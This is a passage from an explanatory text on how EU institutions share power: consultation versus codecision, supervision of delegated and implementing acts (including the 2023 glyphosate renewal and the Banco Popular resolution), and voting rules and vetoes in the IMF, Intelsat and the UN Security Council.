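| 6 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |

Moving from consultation with five votes to codecision would help states 1 to 4 and hurt states 5 to 7. Every government must agree to a treaty change, so the three losers would need compensation elsewhere or another reason to accept it.

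The outcome of 6 depends on what state 3 expects to happen if it votes no. *Why do member states empower the European Parliament?* (König, 2008) describes two approaches. In Christophe Crombez's approach, state 3 compares the proposal with the status quo, which gives 6. In earlier work, George Tsebelis assumed that the ministers could instead agree unanimously on their own text. All seven states can accept 2 in place of 0, so state 3 would compare the Commission's proposal with 2 and reject anything above 4. Consultation would then produce 4, the most that codecision allows.

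The right answer depends on whether the ministers could agree on a text of their own. State 7 might refuse to discuss one while 6 was still possible. König points out that the Commission can also threaten to withdraw its proposal if the Council tries to change its substance. Withdrawal would leave the Commission worse off in this example, because it prefers 2 to nothing. But it negotiates with the same governments all the time and might accept one loss to make its next threat more believable.

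### What the right to be heard is worth

In the example, consultation gives the Parliament no influence, but in practice the Parliament can at least make the Council wait for its opinion. The EU's Court of Justice established this in a dispute over isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch. In 1979 the Council asked for the Parliament's opinion on a regulation limiting isoglucose production, then adopted the regulation before the opinion arrived. Roquette Frères, a French producer, challenged it in case 138/79. The Court annulled the regulation in 1980, holding that the Council had to receive the Parliament's opinion, not just ask for it.

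The judgment did not give the Parliament a veto. The Court noted that the Council had not tried every way of getting the Parliament's opinion, such as requesting an extra session. In 1995 the Court upheld a regulation on trade preferences that the Council had adopted without an opinion, because the Parliament had agreed to treat the matter as urgent and then ended its session without voting. The isoglucose producers also gained little from the earlier judgment, because the Council consulted the Parliament, reintroduced the production limits with retroactive effect, and won when producers sued again.

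Kardasheva measured the Parliament's influence under each procedure. She collected 1,465 proposals that the EU institutions started and completed between May 1999 and April 2007, 925 under consultation and 540 under codecision. For each proposal that the Parliament amended, she identified the issues on which it wanted a change. She counted an issue as a success if the final law at least partly met the Parliament's demand and the change was more than a technical correction.

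| Proposals | Issues contested | Share the Parliament won |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, all amended proposals | 802 | 25.9% |
| Consultation, 38 proposals that the Parliament delayed | 85 | 71.8% |
| Consultation, other amended proposals | 717 | 20.5% |
| Codecision, all amended proposals | 1,567 | 65.2% |

To delay a proposal, the Parliament usually voted on its amendments and then sent the proposal back to a committee instead of issuing its opinion. The Council could see what the Parliament wanted but could not adopt the law without the opinion. The opinion followed about five months later on average, which suggests that the Parliament mostly wanted to negotiate rather than to kill the proposals. Delay worked best when the Commission had set a deadline and the governments had not already reached a deal among themselves.

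The gap between 71.8% and 20.5% probably overstates the effect of delay, because the Parliament chose which proposals to hold up and may have picked those where the governments were most likely to give way. Thirteen of the 38 were budget proposals that one member of the Parliament was handling, so their outcomes are not independent. Still, delay remained a strong predictor of success after Kardasheva accounted for urgency, the Commission's support and the type of issue.

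The Parliament also linked consultation proposals to laws over which it had a veto. In 2005 the Commission proposed three acts for a new version of the Schengen Information System, a database that border guards and police share. Two fell under codecision and one under consultation, but the Parliament insisted on negotiating all three as a package. Such deals are less reliable when one side has to keep its promise later. The Council promised to cooperate closely with the Parliament on later justice and security proposals in return for quick agreement on a law about storing telephone and internet data, but according to Kardasheva, it did not keep that promise in the Schengen negotiations.

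The Parliament won more often when it had a veto, but these figures do not show how much it would have won on the same laws under the other procedure. Codecision and consultation covered different subjects, and the Parliament contested about 3.3 issues per amended proposal under codecision and 1.6 under consultation. Its demands may also depend on its power, since a Parliament that expects to lose may not ask.

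### Where governments kept unanimity

Consultation used to cover many subjects on which governments had already given up their vetoes. Of the consultation proposals that the Parliament amended in the period Kardasheva studied, only 34% needed unanimity in the Council. More than a third concerned farming or fisheries, where a qualified majority was normally enough. The Lisbon Treaty moved most lawmaking on both to codecision in 2009.

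Consultation now remains mainly where every government also has a veto. Tax is the clearest case, but others include social security, cross-border family law and some police cooperation. Exceptions include rules for applying competition law, which the Council adopts by qualified majority after consulting the Parliament. On tax, the government that least wants a change determines how far the law can move, as state 1 does in the example, and the Parliament can do little more than delay.

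Governments can give up unanimity without rewriting the treaties. Under a passerelle clause, the national leaders can move a subject to qualified majority voting or to codecision. They must all agree, so any government that wants to keep its veto can block the change. The European Parliament must also consent, and any national parliament can stop the move by objecting within six months.

In September 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for qualified majority voting in some areas, such as foreign policy. Governments can also get around a veto by choosing a different legal basis. In December 2025 the Council used an economic emergency provision, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep Russian central bank assets frozen indefinitely. Until then, the freeze had depended on sanctions that governments had to renew unanimously every six months. The new legal basis removed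 the veto over this one measure but left the unanimity rule for sanctions in place.

### Why governments gave the Parliament a veto

In the seven-state example, codecision appeals to the more reluctant governments because the Parliament is cautious, but the real Parliament usually wants more integration than the governments do. In 25 of the 66 Commission proposals from 1999 and 2000 in König's data, the existing law lay at the least integrationist end of the scale and the Parliament at the opposite end.

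If the Parliament in the example wants 9 instead of 2, a compromise halfway between it and state 3 is 6. On Crombez's approach, codecision then yields the same result as consultation. On Tsebelis's approach, codecision moves the outcome from 4 to 6, which is worse for states 1 to 4. Yet all the governments agreed to introduce codecision in the Maastricht Treaty (in effect from 1993) and to strengthen it in the Amsterdam Treaty (in effect from 1999).

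Codecision also takes power from the Commission, because the Council and the Parliament can rewrite its proposal together. Tsebelis and Garrett cite evidence that final laws followed the Commission's opinion on the Parliament's amendments 85% of the time under cooperation, an intermediate procedure introduced in 1987, and 70% of the time under the first version of codecision.

Codecision may have weakened the Commission without governments intending it to. Tsebelis and Garrett argue that governments generally understand the treaties they sign and often correct mistakes of detail later. Under the first version of codecision, if conciliation failed, the Council could put its own text to the Parliament, and that text became law unless an absolute majority of members rejected it. The Parliament adopted an internal rule that it would first ask the Council to withdraw any such text and, if the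 Council refused, would try to vote it down. It carried out this threat in 1994. In 1998 the Council decided not to reintroduce its text on another law, and the Amsterdam Treaty then abolished the option.

Rasmussen (2000), in *Institutional Games Rational Actors Play*, argues instead that the Parliament gains power by using the treaties' room for interpretation to establish new practices. Governments that think mainly about the short term then write those practices into the next treaty. The history of codecision fits this account at least as well, because the governments gave up an option that the Parliament had already made difficult to use.

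König suggests that codecision can help governments because the Parliament often does not know which state's vote is decisive in the Council. If the Parliament wants 9 and the Council truthfully presents state 3's position, they meet halfway at 6. If the Council pretends it can go no further than state 1's ideal point, they meet at 5. Under consultation, the Council cannot easily bluff the Commission this way, because the Commission attends Council meetings and knows each government's position.

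The advantage depends on the Parliament being somewhat uncertain, so the bluff fails if the Commission or a sympathetic government tells it the truth. In König's simulation, the advantage also shrinks when the Parliament is so uncertain that one offer seems about as likely to succeed as another. The Parliament then has less reason to concede and moves back towards what it wants.

Other scholars put more weight on democratic legitimacy. Berthold Rittberger argues that governments gave the European Parliament power because sharing sovereignty had weakened national parliaments. A national parliament can hold a minister responsible for accepting a law the minister could have vetoed. Once other states can outvote that minister, the national parliament loses much of this control, which a stronger European Parliament can partly replace.

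The survival of consultation alongside unanimity fits both explanations, so it does not settle the dispute. It fits the legitimacy explanation because national parliaments keep more control where their ministers have a veto, and it fits Tsebelis and Garrett's because governments have less need of a counterweight to the Commission when each has a veto.

Earlier tests gave the bargaining explanations little support. König reports that Bräuninger and colleagues' study of the Amsterdam negotiations found that expected benefits could explain the wider use of qualified majority voting, but found no similar evidence for the Parliament's new powers. Another study found that the Parliament's participation slowed lawmaking, so governments are unlikely to have empowered it to speed lawmaking up. Public support for integration has not risen as the Parliament gained power, but this is weak evidence against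 the legitimacy explanation, because the governments may have hoped for greater legitimacy and been disappointed.

König tested his own explanation on five laws for which he had data on both each government's position and the position the Council took in conciliation. These positions mostly matched, but in two cases the Council had presented the position of a minority of its members.

One of these laws gave artists a share of the price when their works were resold. On a scale from 0 to 100, ten states took a position of 82, four took 9 and the United Kingdom took 1. The Parliament's position was between 90 and 100. The Council negotiated from about 10, and the final law was at about 70. If the Council had presented the majority's position of 82, meeting the Parliament halfway would have produced a law between 86 and 91.

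The Council's bluff seems to have worked mainly for the five reluctant states. The ten states in the majority ended up 12 points from what they wanted, but would have been 4 to 9 points away if the Council had been honest. The British government had threatened to block the law by claiming a vital national interest, and the Council's position looks more like a concession to that threat than a tactic that helped all the governments.

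The other law concerned tobacco products. On health warnings, eleven governments wanted a position of about 50 and the Parliament wanted 100. The Council argued for the status quo, but the outcome was 90, closer to the Parliament's position than the midpoint of 75. On how manufacturers could describe their products, seven governments agreed with the Parliament and could have told it what the others would accept.

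These cases show that governments can sometimes mislead the Parliament, but they give little reason to think governments created codecision to do so. König himself says that a few cases are not enough to decide between the explanations. The legitimacy explanation is somewhat stronger for the Amsterdam reform, mainly because the bargaining models do not easily explain that reform.

### How a veto affects the way laws are applied

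The Commission also carries out many EU laws, and Tsebelis and Garrett argue that it has more freedom when those laws are hard to change. If the seven states already have a common standard and the Commission shifts it in applying the law, the states can correct the Commission only by passing a new law.

If a new law needs unanimity, the Commission can apply the standard at 7, because state 7 will block any correction. If it needs five votes, states 1 to 5 will overturn anything above 5. If it needs five votes and the approval of a Parliament that wants 9, the Commission can go as far as 9. A state's veto can therefore stop a strict new law but may not stop the Commission from applying an existing law strictly, so EU governments keep other controls over the Commission when they let it fill in the details of a law.

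## How EU governments supervise decisions after delegating them

EU laws often let the Commission decide details such as which pesticides farmers may use or what an investment company must tell small savers. This saves governments time, but they keep a right to intervene.

The Commission acts under existing laws in two main ways. A delegated act adds to a law or amends it, while an implementing act settles how to apply it uniformly across the EU. In 2016 the Commission adopted 137 delegated acts and 1,494 implementing acts. The choice between them matters most to the Parliament, which can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act. The boundary between the two is unclear, so the institutions negotiated criteria for drawing it. Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, describes these criteria as non-binding.

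### Delegated acts

Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* allows a law to give the Commission power over the law's "non-essential" elements. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The AI Act, for instance, gives the Commission such a power over the Act's compute threshold.

The law can also let the Parliament or the Council object to a delegated act within a fixed period. An objection from either one stops the act, but neither can amend it. If neither objects in time, the act takes effect. A clause in EU trade mark law, reproduced on the intellectual property website IPPT, gives them two months.

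The Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the act. The Council needs a qualified majority, set at the higher threshold of 20 states with 65% of the population because it is not voting on a Commission proposal. A government therefore needs at least 19 allies in the Council to stop a delegated act, though it may have needed only three to block the law that authorized it.

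The Parliament has sometimes easily reached the majority it needs to reject a delegated act. In September 2016 it voted 602 to 4 to reject one on the information sheets that sellers of investment products must give to small investors. The Commission rewrote the act, and the EU postponed the new rules by a year. But in July 2022, opponents of a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments won only 278 of the 353 votes they needed.

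The law may also let the Parliament or the Council revoke the Commission's delegated power, by the same majorities. Under the trade mark clause, delegated acts already in force remain valid after revocation, so a government that missed the deadline for objecting to an act cannot use revocation to undo it.

The best available figures on objections come from the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, an older procedure for amending the details of laws. The Parliament and the Council could also block measures under it. In 2018 the Commission adopted 90 measures this way and the Parliament opposed one, according to a Commission report summarised by Parltrack. There was also one objection in 2017. Objections may have been rare because the Commission avoided proposals it expected to lose, or because legislators rarely had the time or the votes to object. The measures had also gone through a committee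 of national officials first, which may have removed some reasons to object.

### Implementing acts

National governments normally apply EU law themselves. Under Article 291, a law can give this task to the Commission where uniform conditions are needed, and the governments then supervise it through committees of national officials. This system is called comitology. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out the two procedures the committees follow. A Commission official chairs each committee but has no vote.

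In the advisory procedure, the committee gives its opinion by a simple majority. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of the opinion but is not bound by it, so governments have only a consultation right. The German think tank cep criticised the regulation because neither the governments nor the EU's legislators can veto an advisory-procedure act that exceeds the Commission's powers. The Parliament or the Council can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds those powers, and the Commission must then review the draft but may keep it.

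The examination procedure generally applies to rules of general scope and to subjects such as farming, health, the environment, trade and tax. The committee votes by the Council's usual qualified majority, which is at least 15 states with at least 65% of the population. The Commission must adopt the draft if that majority supports it and may not adopt it if that majority opposes it. If neither side has enough votes, the committee has delivered "no opinion", and the Commission may normally adopt the draft anyway.

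The Commission cannot always go ahead immediately after a vote with no opinion. It must stop if the draft concerns tax, financial services or the health or safety of people, animals or plants, if the underlying law requires it to stop, or if a simple majority of states, currently 14, opposes the draft. It can then offer the committee an amended version within two months of the vote or refer the draft to an appeal committee within one month of the vote.

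The appeal committee also consists of national representatives under a Commission chair, and it uses the same qualified majority. It has two months to give an opinion. If it cannot reach one either, the Commission may adopt the draft, so a simple majority of states against a draft can delay it and force another discussion but cannot block it.

| Procedure | Who can stop the act | What happens if no side has the required majority |
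|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | A majority of all members of the Parliament, or 20 states with 65% of the population | The act takes effect |
| Advisory procedure | Nobody | The Commission decides |
| Examination procedure, ordinary case | 15 states with 65% of the population | The Commission may adopt the act |
| Examination procedure, health, tax or finance | 15 states with 65% of the population | The draft needs an appeal or a new vote; after an appeal, the Commission may adopt it |
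| Definitive multilateral safeguard measures, a type of trade protection | Any group large enough to prevent a qualified majority in favour | The Commission may not adopt the act |

In urgent cases, a law can allow the Commission to act before consulting the committee. The measure then applies for up to six months unless the law says otherwise, and the Commission must submit it to the committee within 14 days. Under the examination procedure, the Commission must repeal the measure immediately if a qualified majority votes against it. Governments can therefore still veto the measure, but it may have had most of its effect by then.

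When a committee's chair collects votes in writing, a government that does not reply by the deadline counts as having agreed. Any one government can end the written vote and ask for a meeting, unless the underlying law provides otherwise. An explicit abstention, by contrast, makes both a positive and a negative opinion harder to reach, so in the examination procedure it is in effect a vote to let the Commission decide.

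Few drafts reach the appeal committee. According to the *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees during 2013*, the European Commission referred 23 drafts to it from March 2011 to the end of 2013. All but two concerned health and consumer protection, mainly pesticides and genetically modified food and feed. According to Parltrack, the committee discussed 12 drafts in 2018 and gave no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted 11.

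Genetically modified food and feed is the extreme case of deadlock. By early 2017, no vote on authorising these products, even on appeal, had produced a qualified majority for or against. For example, a June 2013 vote on SmartStax, a genetically modified maize, ended with no opinion (Comitology Register, *Overall Voting Result on a Formal Opinion*, 2013).

Governments may have had influence in these cases despite the lack of negative opinions. Committee members can suggest amendments until the vote, and the chair must look for a solution with the widest possible support. If the Commission expects to lose the vote, it can change its draft first. But on the subjects where governments disagree most, they have often left the final decision to the Commission.

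### Glyphosate in 2023

In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans. The EU's food safety and chemicals agencies disagreed. The European Commission decides whether an active substance is acceptable, and national authorities then decide which products containing it may be sold in their countries.

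The approval of glyphosate was due to expire on 15 December 2023. After the food safety agency reported in July that it had found no critical areas of concern, the Commission proposed renewing it for ten years. On 13 October, 18 states voted in favour, Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, and six, including France and Germany, abstained.

The 18 states in favour exceeded the 15 required, but they had only about 55% of the EU's population, short of the required 65%. The three opponents were even further from the majority needed to reject the draft. Because the draft concerned health, the Commission could not adopt it at that point. It referred the draft to the appeal committee, which also failed to reach a qualified majority on 16 November. The Commission said it was obliged to decide before glyphosate's approval expired, and on 28 November it renewed the approval until December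 2033. The new approval bans using glyphosate to dry out crops before harvest.

When the examination procedure covers a sensitive subject such as food safety or the environment, the Commission is supposed to avoid, as far as possible, acting against a predominant position in the appeal committee. This rule did not protect the opponents of glyphosate, because they were a small minority. Other states abstained, which prevented a majority in favour but did not create a majority against.

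Abstaining may have been a way to avoid blame rather than to control the Commission. Governments that expected the Commission to renew glyphosate's approval could abstain, keep the weedkiller available to their farmers and tell its critics that they had not voted for it. Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker complained in 2016 that the rules forced the Commission to decide on glyphosate when governments could not. In February 2017 the Commission proposed to ignore abstentions when counting votes in the appeal committee and to publish how each state had voted. If abstentions were ignored in the October 2023 vote, 18 of 21 states would have been in favour, with more than 90% of the voting states' population. Parltrack later described the 2017 proposal as blocked in negotiations between the institutions.

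A government may also abstain because its coalition parties disagree, even if none of them is trying to shift responsibility to Brussels. The German coalition had promised to take glyphosate off the market, but while the agriculture minister, a Green, opposed the renewal, the liberal Free Democrats supported it.

The previous renewal suggests that withholding votes can give governments some control. In 2017 the Commission proposed a ten-year renewal, then cut it to five years because it lacked a majority. That November, a committee vote on the five-year proposal still produced no opinion. Later that month, Germany switched from abstaining to voting in favour, and the appeal committee approved the renewal with the votes of governments representing just over 65% of the EU population. The Commission seems to have valued the governments' approval enough to make a large concession for it. In 2023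 it kept its proposal at ten years and adopted it without their approval.

Withholding votes therefore gives governments bargaining power while the Commission is still looking for a majority, but little once it is willing to take responsibility alone. If a renewal had needed a positive opinion, as safeguard measures do, France and Germany could have ended the approval by abstaining, but they would have found it much harder to deny responsibility for the result.

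### Failing banks and the 24-hour window

A failing bank may need a decision overnight, which is too fast for a committee that can take months to give an opinion. In 2014 the EU created the Single Resolution Mechanism to deal with failing banks in the euro area and in other states that join the EU's banking union. Its central institution is an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board. When a bank is failing, the Board checks whether a private rescue is realistic and whether the public interest calls for something other than ordinary insolvency. If it decides to intervene, it adopts a resolution scheme, which sets out who bears the losses and what happens to the bank's business.

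The Board then sends the scheme to the Commission, which has 24 hours under Regulation 806/2014 to endorse it or object to its discretionary aspects. In the first 12 hours, the Commission can also propose that the Council object to the scheme because it is not in the public interest, or change the amount it takes from a common fund. The Council decides by simple majority and can object only if the Commission has proposed it.

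If the Council rejects the scheme on public interest grounds, the bank goes through insolvency under national law. If the Commission objects to the scheme's discretionary aspects or the Council approves a change to the amount drawn from the fund, the Board has eight hours to revise the scheme.

A 1958 judgment did much to shape this procedure. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a bill it had received under a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had left bodies established under Belgian private law to run much of the scheme. In case 9/56, the Court of Justice annulled the High Authority's decision ordering Meroni to pay.

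Under the Meroni doctrine, an EU institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body if it can supervise how that body uses them. It cannot delegate discretion wide enough to let that body make policy, because this would shift responsibility away from the institution the treaty chose. The Court applied these limits more flexibly in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged the EU securities markets agency's power to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the law defined it closely and courts could review its use.

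Deciding which investors should bear a bank's losses can involve wide discretion, so the EU's legislators gave the Commission and the Council a part in the decision, even though the Board has the expertise and carries out most of the work.

The procedure had its first full test with Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank that was running out of cash. On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank concluded that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The next day the Board adopted a scheme that wiped out the shareholders and some bondholders and sold the bank to its competitor Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the scheme the same morning.

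The Commission had only a few hours to assess the sale of the bank, but it takes part in the Board's meetings as an observer, so it could follow the case before it received the scheme. If it influenced the substance, it probably did so during those preparations. The Council had no formal role in the decision because the Commission did not ask it to object or to change the amount from the fund.

Investors challenged the scheme in the EU courts. In June 2022 the General Court, which hears such cases first, dismissed several leading actions on their merits. The Commission appealed in one of them, case C-551/22 P, arguing that the action was inadmissible because the investors had sued only the Board. In June 2024 the Court of Justice agreed. It held that the scheme had become legally binding only through the Commission's endorsement, so the investors should have challenged the endorsement.

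The regulation describes the Commission's power partly as an objection right, since a scheme may enter into force only if nobody objects within 24 hours. Under the Court's ruling, it looks more like an assent right, because the scheme has no binding effect without the Commission's endorsement. The ruling also means the Commission must defend in court a choice that the Board largely prepared.

### When legislators give the Commission discretion

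Legislators decide whether to delegate before any of these controls apply, and if they distrust the Commission, they can write a more detailed law instead. *Institutionalism and Commission's Executive Discretion* (Franchino 1998) tests a model of that choice, in which legislators weigh the Commission's ability to respond to unforeseen events against the risk that it will depart from their wishes. The model predicts more discretion when legislators know less, when the decisive government's preferences are closer to the Commission's, and when the Council votes by qualified majority.

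The last prediction follows from the seven-state example if each state's ideal point now measures how much discretion it wants to give the Commission, which starts with none and wants 10. The Commission again gets up to 6 when five votes are required, but no more than 2 under unanimity. The prediction applies only to new laws, because when the Commission already has discretion, a voting rule that makes it harder to grant more also makes it harder to take any away.

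This claim concerns an earlier stage than Tsebelis and Garrett's argument that unanimity gives the Commission more freedom, though the two seem to contradict each other. Governments that need unanimity may find it hard to correct the Commission later, which gives them a reason to grant it less power at the start.

Franchino sampled 100 of the 1,033 new directives and regulations that the European Community adopted between July 1987 and November 1993. He listed eight kinds of task that a law can give the Commission, from receiving information to taking binding decisions and managing spending programmes. Each law scored one point for every kind of task it gave the Commission.

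The formal voting rule made no substantial difference to delegation. But by convention, governments often sought unanimity on farming even when the treaty allowed a majority vote. When Franchino counted farming laws as unanimous, unanimity reduced the Commission's score by about one point, and the model explained 55% of the variation instead of 48%. An informal veto seems to have limited delegation even where the treaty didn't require unanimity.

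Information had the largest effect. Franchino used the length of a law to measure how complex its subject was, and an extra 1,000 words was associated with about two more points of discretion. But a longer law also has more room to list tasks for the Commission, which may explain part of this relationship. The discretion index is also crude, because it counts receiving a notification as much as making a binding decision.

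The evidence on preferences was weaker. Franchino had no direct measure of what each government wanted, so he used surveys of whether citizens thought their country's membership of the Community was a good thing. Moving from the least favourable year to the most favourable added less than one point. The European Parliament's opinions also made almost no difference to how much discretion the Commission received.

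Governments that gave the Commission more discretion also tended to supervise it through stricter committees. This fits the idea that they treat control as a condition for delegating.

Franchino later studied 158 major laws in *Delegating Powers in the European Community*. The Council again relied more on the Commission when it could decide by qualified majority. It gave more authority to national institutions when laws required unanimity or specialised technical knowledge. The result on technical knowledge qualifies the earlier finding about complexity. National administrations were the main source of policy expertise, so a government that needs experts does not necessarily have to delegate to the Commission.

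The Parliament's growing power over lawmaking gave governments another reason to delegate. Until 2006 the Parliament had little say in how the Commission implemented laws, even where codecision gave it a veto over the laws themselves. Héritier and Moury (2011), in *Contested Delegation*, argue that the Council and the Commission therefore moved decisions from legislation to committees. The Council also insisted on the regulatory committee, the strictest type at the time. The Commission needed a qualified majority in that committee to adopt its draft. Without one, it had to send a proposal to the Council, and could adopt the measure itself only if the Council failed to decide in time.

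To test the argument, Héritier and Moury collected 102 proposals for new environmental laws from 1994 to 2008. The Amsterdam Treaty, signed in 1997 and in force from 1999, introduced codecision for these laws. The share of proposals that delegated powers to the Commission rose from 25% before the signing to 53% between signing and entry into force, and then rose slightly after that.

The Council also became more willing to accept delegation. It rejected four of 11 delegating proposals before the treaty was signed, but only one of 34 afterwards. (These add up to 45, although the article gives a total of 44.) Regulatory committees made up almost none of the committees that the Commission proposed in 1994, half in 1997 and all after 2005. The Commission seems to have accepted stricter control in return for wider powers.

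Héritier and Moury read the increase before 1999 as the Council and the Commission rushing to delegate before the Parliament gained its veto. The timing is not conclusive, because laws took about two years to adopt, so many proposals from 1997 and 1998 would have reached a final decision under codecision. The Commission might have left details out of them to make agreement with the Parliament easier. Héritier and Moury acknowledge that an explanation based on the time and effort of bargaining predicts similar results, and their main test covers only one policy area.

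They expected the Parliament to resist by vetoing delegation, but it rarely did. It deleted the Commission's powers in only two of 29 cases under codecision and one of 15 under the earlier cooperation procedure. More often it tried to narrow them. It rejected or reduced delegation in almost 70% of cases under codecision, compared with a third under cooperation.

In a second set of 315 parliamentary reports, covering all policy areas, the share that tried to restrict the Commission's powers grew from 1994 and reached 70% in early 2006. That year's reform created the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, which let the Parliament veto many of the Commission's implementing measures. By 2008 the share had fallen to zero.

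## Who can block: unanimity, weighted votes and reserved vetoes

Most joint bodies have no elected parliament like the EU's, so a government that joins one depends more on the voting rule. The rule determines whether the government can block a decision alone and, if not, how many allies it needs.

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, sort voting rules into three types. Under unanimity, every state can block alone. Under majority voting, states have equal votes and none can block without allies. Under weighted voting, some states have more votes than others, and a state with a large enough share may be able to block alone. A treaty can also reserve a veto for named states, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council.

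### What a higher majority costs

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes a trade-off in setting the required majority. A higher majority makes decisions harder to reach because more states have to agree, but it also lowers the risk of exploitation because the winners can outvote fewer states.

Suppose five states vote on a series of proposals. Each state has an 80% chance of gaining from any one proposal, independently of the others, and votes for whatever benefits it.

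| Votes required | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that a given state is outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0% |

With thirty states instead of five, only about one proposal in 800 would get unanimous support.

These rules also don't reflect how much each state has at stake. If four states would each gain 1 from a proposal and a fifth would lose 10, a majority can pass it even though the group as a whole loses 6. If the four would each gain 10 and the fifth would lose 1, the fifth can block the proposal under unanimity unless the others compensate it. Once compensation is possible, a state that would gain anyway may threaten to vote no in the hope of being paid.

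Posner and Sykes find fault with all the major voting systems and suggest a different one, quadratic voting. States would buy votes, and the total price would be the square of the number bought, so one vote would cost 1 and ten would cost 100. A state with ten times as much at stake would buy about ten times as many votes. The fifth state would win the first of these two votes by 10 to 4 and lose the second by 40 to 1. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon. Poorer governments would also be unlikely to accept a system in which rich ones can more easily afford votes.

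Another advantage of unanimity is that governments have little reason to break a rule they could have vetoed. Blake and Payton therefore expect compliance to be highest under unanimity. The advantage can fade if governments change their minds, because any state that still likes the old rule can block a revision.

### One state's veto in the IMF

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries in financial difficulty. It divides about 5% of votes equally among its members and the rest in proportion to their quotas, the sums they subscribe to the Fund. The United States has about 16.5% of the total, while Japan and China have a little over 6% each.

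Most IMF decisions need a simple majority, so the other members can outvote the United States. But changing the quotas or amending the Fund's treaty requires 85% of the votes, and the United States has a veto because it holds 16.5%. In general, a member can block a decision alone if its share is larger than 100% minus the required majority. Blocking a decision that needs 70% takes more than 30% of the votes, so the United States would need allies with more than 13.5%.

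Other members can block an 85% decision only as a group. The EU's 27 governments have about a quarter of the votes, so they could block one if they all agreed. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14% between them, so they would need at least one more ally.

The United States has kept its veto in the International Monetary Fund despite a large fall in its share of the votes. The Fund's original treaty required 80% of the votes for an amendment, when the United States had about a third. As the American share fell towards 20%, the members raised the requirement to 85%, in a reform that took effect in 1978.

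A veto of this kind is most useful to a government that wants to keep the existing distribution of power. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package to double quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share towards emerging economies. The package could not take effect without US approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015, so the old quotas stayed in force for those five years.

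Weighted votes may also affect who receives funding. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) argues that when contributions buy votes, large economies can steer funds towards the partners they prefer. It finds no such pattern in the UN, where votes do not depend on contributions. The comparison is suggestive, but the two kinds of organisation also do different work. A lender has to judge which governments will repay, and those governments may often be partners of its main members.

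### Intelsat's sixty days

Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture to build a global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and thought that a system shared with allies would provide it. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, but did not have the technology.

Votes in the early Intelsat arrangement depended on each member's expected use of the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial American share as 60.1% and its minimum as 50.5%. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so a minimum of 50.5% implies that the United States started with about 61% rather than 60.1%.

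The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required the governing committee to aim for unanimity. If that failed, a simple majority could decide routine matters, so the United States, with 61 of the 100 votes, could decide them alone. On fourteen listed matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which meant a total of 73.5.

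The other members had only 39 votes, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States. The Western Europeans could also block a proposal if they all refused, because they had 30.5 of those 39 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5, so with their support the United States could reach only 69.5, which was too few to pass the proposal.

After 60 days, the required margin on some matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The total needed was then 69.5, which the United States could reach with Canada, Australia and Japan. On these matters, the Europeans together could therefore delay a decision but no longer block it.

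Even the delay depended on the European members voting together. If European members with four votes sided with the United States, the proposal reached 73.5 votes and could pass at once. Britain and France each had more than four votes, so support from either was enough. According to Forethought, Britain had secured the European countries' freedom to vote separately, which made a united refusal less likely.

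The lower margin applied to only four of the fourteen matters (the type of satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches), and only for the work needed for basic global coverage. The Europeans could still block decisions on other matters, such as the charges for using the satellites or the financial terms for new members. The drafters seem to have limited the veto only where a long dispute would do the most harm, by delaying the first satellites.

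New members could also weaken the Europeans' position even if the rule stayed the same. If newcomers had taken the full 17%, the Western European share would have fallen to about 25%, and members outside Europe and the United States would have had about 24%. The United States could then have got the extra 12.5 votes it needed without any European support, even in the first 60 days.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the treaty was temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. A substantive decision by the new board needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three of its governors. With 40%, the United States could keep a proposal from reaching two thirds, but the proposal could still pass by the second route unless three other governors also opposed it. The United States could therefore no longer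 block a decision alone.

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise force. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected for two years. Any decision not about procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and fails if a permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision.

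The five permanent members of the UN Security Council need the votes of at least four elected members to pass a resolution, and any seven elected members can block one by withholding their votes. Forethought attributes the veto to demands from the great powers and the high majority requirement to demands from smaller states.

These two blocking powers are far from equal. The Shapley–Shubik index compares them by assuming that members back a resolution one at a time, in random order, and counting the member whose support allows it to pass as decisive. An elected member is decisive only if exactly eight others have already joined, including all five permanent members. This happens in about 0.19% of the possible orders, while each permanent member is decisive in about 19.6%. On this measure, the five permanent members together have 98% of the power. The index ignores abstentions and treats all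 alliances as equally likely, so it describes the voting rule more accurately than members' actual political influence.

A member must also be present to use its veto. In June 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the UN Security Council over who should hold China's seat, the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea resist the North's invasion. The Soviet Union returned in August and could then block further resolutions.

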